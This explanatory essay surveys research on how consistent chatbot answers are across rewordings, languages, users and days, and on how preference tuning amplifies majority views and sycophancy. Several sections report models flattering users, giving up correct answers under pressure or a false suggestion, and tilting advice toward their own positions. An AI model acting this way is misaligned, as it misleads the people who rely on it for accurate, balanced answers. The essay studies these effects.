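| Wrights, Wrights, Santos-Dumont, Santos-Dumont | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Wrights, Wrights, Santos-Dumont, "disputed" | 1 of 6 | 17% |

One different answer halves the score, even though three-quarters of the answers are the same. A tester who instead reported the share of the most common answer would score the second row at 75%.

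Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a model credits the Wrights 80% of the time and Santos-Dumont 20% of the time, whatever the wording, two answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The tester therefore also needs to repeat one wording several times, and count only the disagreement beyond what repetition produces as an effect of rewording.

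Answers can vary a lot even when the question is not reworded. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) asked 13 models whether they agreed with 14 disputed statements, asking each question four times in the same words. All four yes-or-no answers matched in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian.

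### Paraphrases and related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) made the broadest comparison of wordings in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They tested open models and GPT-4o, all of which are now old, and gave some of the questions to 165 people.

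They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option instead of counting matching pairs. Their score is zero if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches from certain support to certain opposition. The table shows the scores for related questions on the same topic, such as the two about euthanasia. All the topics divide Americans.

| | Average inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
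|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The larger models were at least as consistent as the people on both related questions and paraphrases. However, the scoring may favour the models. A person who answers yes to one wording and no to another gets the maximum inconsistency score, while a model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes gets a low one, even though its most likely answer has also changed.

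Models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. The tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as inconsistent on controversial topics when asked related questions, but GPT-4o was only about 17% more inconsistent. Consistency also varied among the controversial topics. The tuned Llama 3 had an inconsistency score of zero on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while its base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2. The human participants' answers also varied more on some topics than on others.

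Moore and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models less consistent, especially on related questions. Part of this drop may come from how they measure consistency. Fine-tuning tends to push probabilities towards zero or one, so when a tuned model's answer changes, its probabilities shift more than those of a base model that stays near 50%. The paper also contradicts itself about whether Llama 3 became more or less consistent across paraphrases. The developers had not released their fine-tuning data, so the researchers could not look for the cause.

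If a question has one correct answer and a model's answer changes when the question is reworded, at least one of its answers is wrong. To find such errors, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to reword questions. They rewarded it for rewordings that kept the meaning, differed from its other rewordings and made another model answer wrongly. A separate AI judge checked the meaning. For each model they tested, the researchers then took the questions it had first answered correctly and counted how often a rewording led to a wrong answer.

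| Model answering | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, any of five | PopQA, one rewording | PopQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% | 71% | 38% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 71% | 37% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% | 8% | 18% |

These failure rates come from a rewording model that had learned to cause failures, so they are not the rates an ordinary user would see. With one rewording, a smaller version of that model caused errors on 23% of Llama's PopQA questions, compared with 37% for the larger version. The figures also include questions that a model first got right by luck.

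The two columns for PopQA show that GPT-5's errors cluster on certain questions. If a rewording had the same 8.3% chance of causing an error on every question, at least one of five rewordings would cause one on 1 − 0.917⁵, or about 35%, of questions. The actual figure was 18%. GPT-5 appears to know most of the facts it gets right securely, and a minority weakly enough that a different wording can lead to a wrong answer.

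Rewordings not designed to cause errors may do much less damage. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) credited small models with a fact only if they answered two wordings of a question correctly. They did so for 1.5% to 20.9% of 1,500 questions, depending on the model, but these low rates may mostly reflect facts the models did not know in any wording.

A more direct comparison used 47 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer under user pressure. When the researchers asked again, the model was right 24 times with the original wording and 29 times with a new one. When they asked after five unrelated exchanges, the counts were 33 and 37. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 47 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

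Even the best current models sometimes miss easy questions when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind, measures how often models meet this standard. The highest score was 92.4%, for a rival company's model (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Rewording may not be the cause of such failures, since a chatbot that usually answers a question correctly can still get it wrong when someone repeats it under identical conditions.

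### Forced choices and free answers

Many tests of a model's opinions make it choose from a list. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that the positions models chose this way could change when the models answered in their own words. A later study by Barmettler, cited in Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), found that models' abstract positions did not predict how they would vote in actual referendums.

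Moore and colleagues found a smaller effect. Most of the models they tested were somewhat less consistent across related questions when they wrote open-ended answers than when they picked an option. The difference was 27% for one model and 57% for another. Llama 2 was more consistent when it wrote open-ended answers.

In the Romanian history study, Cocu and colleagues asked models for yes-or-no answers, then asked the same models to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 10. Models often reversed their position, for example by answering yes and then giving a low rating. The first prompt forbade the answer "It depends", so a model with no clear leaning still had to choose a side. Some apparent reversals, such as a yes followed by a 4, may therefore be only small moves across the midpoint.

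Some of the statements also combine facts with values. Whether Romanians were a majority in Transylvania in 1918 is a question about population figures, but whether the Treaty of Trianon was unjust to Hungarians depends on a standard of justice. An honest essay on the treaty might explain both sides without amounting to a yes or a no. Forcing a choice makes answers easy to count but removes the qualifications that distinguish a balanced answer from a one-sided one.

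### Framing a plan as new or existing

Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour the status quo. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks about a rule that pauses wind turbines while birds migrate, which reduces the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

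ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, which combined four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts per chatbot. Another AI model classified the 28,800 answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

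On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. That gap means at least 36 in every 100 matched pairs received different advice. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

The researchers also reported an odds ratio of 7.5, which is easy to misread. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, appeared under a line stating that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing. The averages show that they were about twice as likely to back a plan that already existed as one that was new (70 ÷ 34 = 2.1). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

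odds for an existing plan = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33

odds for a new plan = 0.34 ÷ 0.66 = 0.52

The ratio between these odds is about 4.5, still below 7.5. The rest of the gap probably arises because the researchers compared similar prompts with each other before combining the results. Hypothetical figures for two equal groups of prompts show how this can raise the ratio.

| Prompts | Go ahead, new plan | Go ahead, existing plan | Odds ratio |
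|---|---|---|---|
| Small trade-off | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Large trade-off | 11.5% | 49.3% | 7.5 |
| Both groups averaged | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

The odds ratio is 7.5 in each group but 4.5 after averaging. Odds rise steeply as a percentage nears 100, so averaging the percentages before calculating the odds makes the ratio smaller. The researchers also estimated that 6.2% of the variation came from differences between chatbots. Statistical models that estimate this normally compare results within groups, which supports the averaging explanation but doesn't confirm it.

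In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people were more likely to choose an option when it was described as the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments, on how to divide a budget between car safety and highways, and found the same bias in every model it tested, though it was weaker in GPT-4o.

It is debatable whether such a preference is an error. Repealing a rule can disrupt people who have planned around it, and a rule in force has usually survived some scrutiny. A good adviser might therefore want stronger reasons to repeal a rule than to keep it. But this caution also helps keep harmful policies in place, and the Waterloo researchers argue that existing arrangements in climate policy are mostly high in emissions. In the university's announcement, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026),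 one of the researchers, Seth Wynes, suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

A preference for the word "no" could also have contributed. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models leaned towards "no" and towards inaction, so swapping the yes and no sides of a dilemma could change their advice. In the turbine example, answering "no" to a new pause and "no" to a repeal both keep the current policy, so the two prompts cannot distinguish a preference for existing policies from a preference for saying "no" to proposals.

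According to ScholarPeer, the study found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. Chatbots were more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

### The language of the question

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages and analysed 75,896 answers. The table shows how often answers about the first flight named each person, whether or not they gave him the credit.

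| Person and invention | Language linked with the claim | Named in that language | Named in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wrights, aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

The models are more likely to mention Santos-Dumont when asked in Portuguese, but they mention the Wrights in almost every answer, whatever the language. Because the models name famous claimants in every language, asking in a claimant's own language mostly helps those who are less prominent internationally. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the difference. The size of each person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question doesn't explain it either.

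The models usually acknowledged that credit was disputed. Only 4.6% of all answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor, though the rate was 10.0% for the aeroplane and 23.6% for insulin. But most of the questions named two rivals, as in "Who invented X, A or B?". When the question named nobody, 11.2% of answers did so, compared with 3.1% when it named two. A user who doesn't know there is a dispute wouldn't name two rivals, so 11.2% is the better guide for that user.

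Language also had a stronger effect in the open questions. Asking in the language linked with a claimant tripled the odds that an answer mentioned that claimant, compared with an 80% increase across all questions. The models almost always replied in the language of the question, so the results don't show whether reading or writing in that language made the difference. AI models classified the answers, but two models from different companies agreed on 98.4% of the decisions about who was named.

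The Romanian history study found larger shifts on national narratives. For each statement, Cocu and colleagues measured how well the answers in each language matched the consensus across models and languages. Agreement was close to perfect on whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. It was only 0.38 in Hungarian on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, and 0.31 in Russian on whether a population with the same language and culture remained in Dacia after the Romans withdrew.

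Language can also affect accuracy on questions with undisputed answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a two-week test in February 2026, in which six chatbots answered questions about each day's stories from six regional BBC services. Average accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the others. The questions were not translations of one another, so some of the gap may come from the stories rather than the language.

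### The person who asks

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can give two people different answers to identical questions. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this with 160 American ChatGPT users just before the November 2026 midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension asked each person's account the same political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

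The researchers asked twice under each setting, which let them subtract the ordinary variation between answers. Two answers without memory differed somewhat, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by a further 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A difference of that size would result if one answer in ten moved by one point and the rest stayed the same.

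This figure covers shifts in either direction. The average shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found that only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised rather than their tone or sources.

One reader would struggle to notice a shift this small, though it could add up if many voters asked many questions. A few users' answers may also have moved much further than the average. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location, so the comparison may miss some personalisation. The results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change.

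### From one day to the next

Full Fact has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the fact-checkers found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

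Full Fact scores timeliness separately from consistency, which matters because some answers should change over time. A chatbot that gave the same benefit rate before and after the government raised it would be consistent but out of date. Full Fact found several cases of chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

Vasilyev reduced this problem by asking mostly about the past. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Three were versions of Claude, and the others were Gemini and Mistral. Each answered twice a day through its ordinary chat interface.

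| Comparison | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day (Claude and Gemini) | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, same day (Mistral) | 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart (Claude and Gemini) | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day (except the two Opus settings) | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Scores differed more between chatbots than they did for the same chatbot almost a month apart, except with Mistral, whose scores drifted by about a point. Two configurations gave the same action scores with opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons. Scores varied most for the reshaping of the federal judiciary, from −5 to +5.

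Some of the day-to-day change was unrelated to the news. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but that order was randomized again the next day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, which Vasilyev attributes mainly to the new order.

The companies also changed their products during the month. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Mistral's scores shifted when its interface changed, and Claude Opus 5 was more neutral on five days shortly before its successor came out. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes.

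Similar jumps appeared in a much larger data set from the 2024 presidential election. MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). Some shifts followed events, though the researchers caution that the events may not have caused them. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and Harris more with "charismatic" and "strategic". Vasilyev notes that the same data contain abrupt steps, some of which match known model updates and others of which have no known explanation.

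A single day's test can mislead even when the facts haven't changed. Vasilyev cites an audit by Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) of chatbots' answers to prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, the accuracy of the answer changed when the researchers submitted the same prompt in a new chat.

### Whether inconsistency means that a model has no view

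A model that supports a policy in one wording and opposes it in another may seem to have no view on the policy. A view here means only a stable tendency to favour one answer, whether or not the model believes anything. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for holding a value, and Cocu and colleagues conclude from the reversals in their study that the answers come from the task rather than from consistent reasoning.

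Applied strictly, this test would also imply that most people have no views, since the human participants were less consistent than Llama 3 on related questions. It also treats a weak tendency as no tendency. A model that supports a policy 70% of the time, regardless of wording, gives conflicting answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, but the average of many answers would show that it clearly leans towards support.

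A model's leaning can also appear in one task but not in another. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gave six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and identified each model's own position by making it choose a side. The models argued almost equally well for both sides when asked to. When users asked for advice on the same questions, all six shifted towards their own positions, though by very different amounts. A test that looked only at the arguments might have missed the leaning in the advice.

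Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence that a model has no fixed view when they depend on something other than the subject. In the Waterloo study, the recommendation often depended on whether the plan already existed. That shows a stable preference about change, but little sign of a fixed view on a subject such as pausing turbines for birds. Inconsistency is also strong evidence of missing knowledge when the answers vary and none is more common than the rest, as with the three birthdays given for Adam Kalai.

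### Whether consistency means that an answer is right

When a question has only one correct answer, two conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong. Matching answers do not prove that either is right. How much they help depends on how often wrong answers also match. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 90% of its correct answers stay the same across four wordings. The chance that a consistent answer is right is then:

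P(right | consistent) = 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × w)

If 30% of wrong answers also stay the same when the question is reworded, consistency raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 82%. If 85% of wrong answers stay the same, the chance rises only to 61%. Fine-tuned models often repeat their near-certain errors when resampled, so 61% is closer to the truth for those answers.

A consistent answer can also be right for some readers and wrong for others. Full Fact found that several models, when asked about rules that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, gave one nation's rule as though it applied everywhere. A model that repeated that answer for every wording, every day, would get a perfect consistency score and still mislead readers in the other nations. Similarly, a chatbot that named only the Wrights in response to all four wordings would score 100% on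 pairwise agreement without mentioning the dispute.

All five of Vasilyev's configurations ranked the last four administrations in the same order, with Obama's at the top, followed by Biden's, Trump's first and Trump's second. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent rankings would be, because three of the configurations are versions of Claude and all five probably learned from much of the same text. Claude Opus 5 also helped to choose the actions. The shared ranking may be sound, or it may reflect a political leaning the models have in common, and more repetitions would not show which.

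Developers who train models to be consistent face the same difficulty, because if they reward only agreement, a model that gives the same wrong birthday every time scores as well as one that always gives the right birthday. Yu and colleagues tested a model against known answers and found that fine-tuning on their difficult rewordings made it more accurate across different wordings, so the gain was not only in consistency.

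## How preference tuning affects which side an answer takes

Suppose a question has two defensible answers, A and B, and 60% of labellers prefer A. Preference tuning can turn that majority into a model that gives A about 98% of the time, so hardly any reader hears of B. This can happen even if no labeller wants it, because it follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the best solution to preference tuning.

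### From a majority to near-unanimity

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for A means that its score leads B's by:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(s/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the rescaling:

odds of A after tuning = starting odds × e^(0.41/β) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

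If the odds start even, they become 1.5¹⁰ to 1 (about 58 to 1) when β is 0.1, and 1.5 to 1 (a 60% probability) when β is 1.

| Share of A before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |

Of these nine cases, the model matches the labellers only when it starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 1. The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that A and B are the only possible answers. Real training meets none of these conditions fully.

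Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the case where the starting model is already lopsided. If that model gives B zero probability, multiplying by any number leaves it at zero, however many labellers prefer B. They treat training without a penalty as a separate case, in which even a 51% majority for A leads to a model that always gives A.

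To test whether starting models already favor one answer, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers acknowledge that length may explain much of this, because a long answer is far less probable than a short one that makes the same point. The experiment therefore confirms that starting models strongly favor some texts over others, but it doesn't show that they favor some views over others. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence about views. It found that language models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion.

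Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, designed so that an optimally trained model gives answer A 60% of the time when 60% of labellers prefer it. Used alone, this reward made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. Applying the reward only to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability solved the problem, and reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

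Even if a model's answers matched the split in labellers' preferences exactly, each answer would still be one-sided. If 60% of labellers preferred view A and 40% preferred view B, readers would get A or B in the same proportions, and none would learn that the question was contested. Whether the model covers both views in one answer depends on how labellers rate such answers when they see them.

Suppose 60% of raters support view A, 40% support view B, and they all compare an answer that gives only A with one that gives both views. If A's supporters always choose the one-sided answer and B's supporters choose it 20% of the time, it wins 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons, and tuning will favour it. But if A's supporters choose it only 55% of the time, it wins 41%, and tuning with β at 0.1 raises the balanced answer's probability from 50% to 97%. The second case may be more realistic.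 In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people liked a balanced answer almost as much as one that took their own side, and they disliked answers from the other side much more. Tuning can therefore amplify a preference for balanced answers as strongly as a preference for one-sided ones.

### Raters' opinions and the lean of reward models

Labellers who share a political outlook could pass it on to a model by preferring answers they agree with. There is little direct evidence of this, because developers rarely publish their labellers' opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports tuning models on the preferences of particular groups, including Democrats and Republicans. It gives two examples in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly. The Democratic and Republican versions differed in how far they sided with the user, in the same direction on at least three of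 four base models. The researchers chose the posts as illustrations, so these examples show that raters' politics can affect an answer, but not how often.

There is more evidence about reward models. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. They then scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

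They also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets. The datasets covered encyclopedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and simple facts about the world. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset leaned left.

The lean varied by topic. Each figure in the table is the general effect of a statement's political side plus the extra effect for that topic. A negative figure means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different score scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

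| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues tried to explain why training on plain facts would produce a political lean. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared phrasing, by training a simple model that used only short runs of words. This model reproduced the lean on the dataset of simple facts, but its results showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets.

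Accuracy could explain part of the lean. A left-leaning statement about climate change may be closer to the scientific consensus than its right-leaning counterpart, so a model that rewards truth would score it higher. This explanation works less well for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Of the five topics in the table, unions were where the truthfulness-trained models leaned furthest left. The lean could also come from the wording of the statements, since GPT-3.5 may have written better arguments for one side.

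The lean could also come from pretraining, because developers build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of original model affects the reward model. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings, then used them to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

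Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The untuned base models already differed in the same way. The gap narrowed early in training, but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and remained after 77,000 preferences. With roughly 100,000 or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank much further, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

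Christian and colleagues' results make it plausible that a political lean comes from pretraining, but do not show it, because they measured preferences between single words. All 12 truthfulness-trained reward models started from the Pythia family, so a lean from Pythia's pretraining could have appeared in all of them.

It is unclear how much this affects a chatbot's answers. Fulay and colleagues scored isolated political statements, but a chatbot asked about minimum wages would usually write several paragraphs. A reward model that scores one such statement above another may still score a balanced explanation above both.

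### Agreement with the user

The side a sycophantic model takes depends on the user. It could support a policy when talking to people who favour it and oppose the policy when talking to people who don't, and averaging the answers would show no lean.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data that Anthropic had released and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises that work and describes the best-known failure of this kind, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

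Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference tuning makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Tuning increases agreement if agreeing answers tend to score higher than correcting ones, and reduces it if they score lower. The size of the change also depends on how sure the starting model is. If 55% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7. A model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the starting model was unsure.

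Including prompts from both political sides in the training data does not remove the problem. Labellers may favour answers that agree with whoever is asking, and the reward model can learn that general rule from conservative and liberal prompts alike. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may do this because an agreeing answer seems kinder or because the labellers share the user's mistake. They expect shared mistakes to have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

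In one experiment, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

On those prompts, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer more often as the researchers gave it more answers to choose from, while on the remaining prompts it did so less often. Across the full set, a model tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised version it came from, so in that case the increases outweighed the reductions.

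The researchers propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, just enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing. If every endorsing answer scored 0.2 points too high, the deduction would be 0.2. This would keep sycophancy at the starting model's level but not lower it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a view through selective emphasis. The researchers proved that this is the smallest change that works, but they did not train a model with it.

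*Framing the Narrative* (2026) looked at political issues rather than prompts with right answers. It found that putting a liberal or conservative biography in the prompt moved a model's ratings towards that side. The size of the shift varied much more between models and topics than between the three countries in the study. Some models often gave no usable rating, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did this more often with conservative biographies than with liberal ones. The study compared finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training made them responsive to the biography.

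A user who says "No, it was Santos-Dumont" both disagrees with the model and suggests another answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two in an experiment. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers spoiled (of 119) |
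|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Disagrees, suggests nothing | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Most of the answers that the right answer seemed to make worse are probably grading errors, because the model's first reply was already correct under a looser check.

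Tran concludes that answers change when the user supplies a different answer and almost never change through disagreement alone. The second claim is too strong for this model, since disagreement alone made it abandon 60% of its right answers, though it rarely led to a correct replacement. A plain suggestion moved the model about as often when it was wrong (77 of 119, or 65%) as when it was right (57 of 81, or 70%). Adding "you are wrong" to a false suggestion made it less effective. A simple tendency to please an annoyed user would not explain this.

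Among the other models Tran tested, Phi-4 gave up only eight right answers when a user disagreed and offered a wrong one, while Llama 3 8B gave up 56. Tran tested finished models and did not compare stages of training, so these results don't show whether preference tuning caused the sycophancy. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and is usually done by supervised fine-tuning, also increases sycophancy.

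### Whether earlier stages set the stance

A rival explanation is that a model acquires its stances before preference tuning begins. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies throughout. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

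Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training the smaller Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. In both cases, the answers shifted towards the most common stance in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

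The researchers then applied three kinds of preference tuning: PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the starting model. Their figures for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, suggest that the further change was larger than the minimal one they describe. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral answers.

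| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases, by 13 points on average. After PPO and SimPO, almost all of the lost neutral answers became supportive. After DPO, they mostly became opposed on immigration and climate change, and split about evenly between supportive and opposed on abortion. These figures don't measure one-sidedness directly, because an answer that takes a stance may still describe the other side, but a 24-point fall seems too large to call minimal.

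Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited change to the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets, which usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. The arithmetic of preference tuning supports this, because answers with equal scores keep their starting odds. But a very small preference for answers that take a side could still produce the drop in neutrality. If a model starts at 70% neutral and β is 0.1, a fall to 57% requires only 51.4% of labellers to prefer the answer that takes a side, a split that would look almost even in the dataset.

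To test the effect of a clear difference in stance, the researchers built 9,453 artificial pairs, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. When DPO favoured the supportive answers, support on immigration rose by 53 points in the smaller Llama model. When it favoured the opposed answers, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, because it gave few opposed answers after supervised fine-tuning. SimPO raised support by 15 points, and PPO changed almost nothing unless the researchers weakened its penalty.

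The paper reports that a larger β in DPO allowed more movement, the reverse of what the formula implies. The 98% in the first example is therefore better read as the limit training is meant to approach than as a forecast for a particular run.

*Digital Pantheon* (2026), a project that simulates negotiations between political parties, also relies on contrasting pairs. Its developers argue that supervised fine-tuning taught their model to sound like a party but did not stop it from tending towards neutral answers, so they added DPO to penalise them. They do not report a measured comparison of the two stages.

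Other studies support the claim that supervised data matters, even when it seems to have little to do with politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on eight datasets for ordinary tasks such as summarising and classifying text. This changed the models' scores on political questionnaires, and the size of the change depended on the prompt.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned a model on economic material with different slants. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time in a test with two options per question. This share was 42% after right-leaning material, 59% after balanced material and 86% after left-leaning material. The order of the options also had a large effect. After right-leaning material, the model chose the left-leaning option 62% of the time when it came first and 23% when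 it came second.

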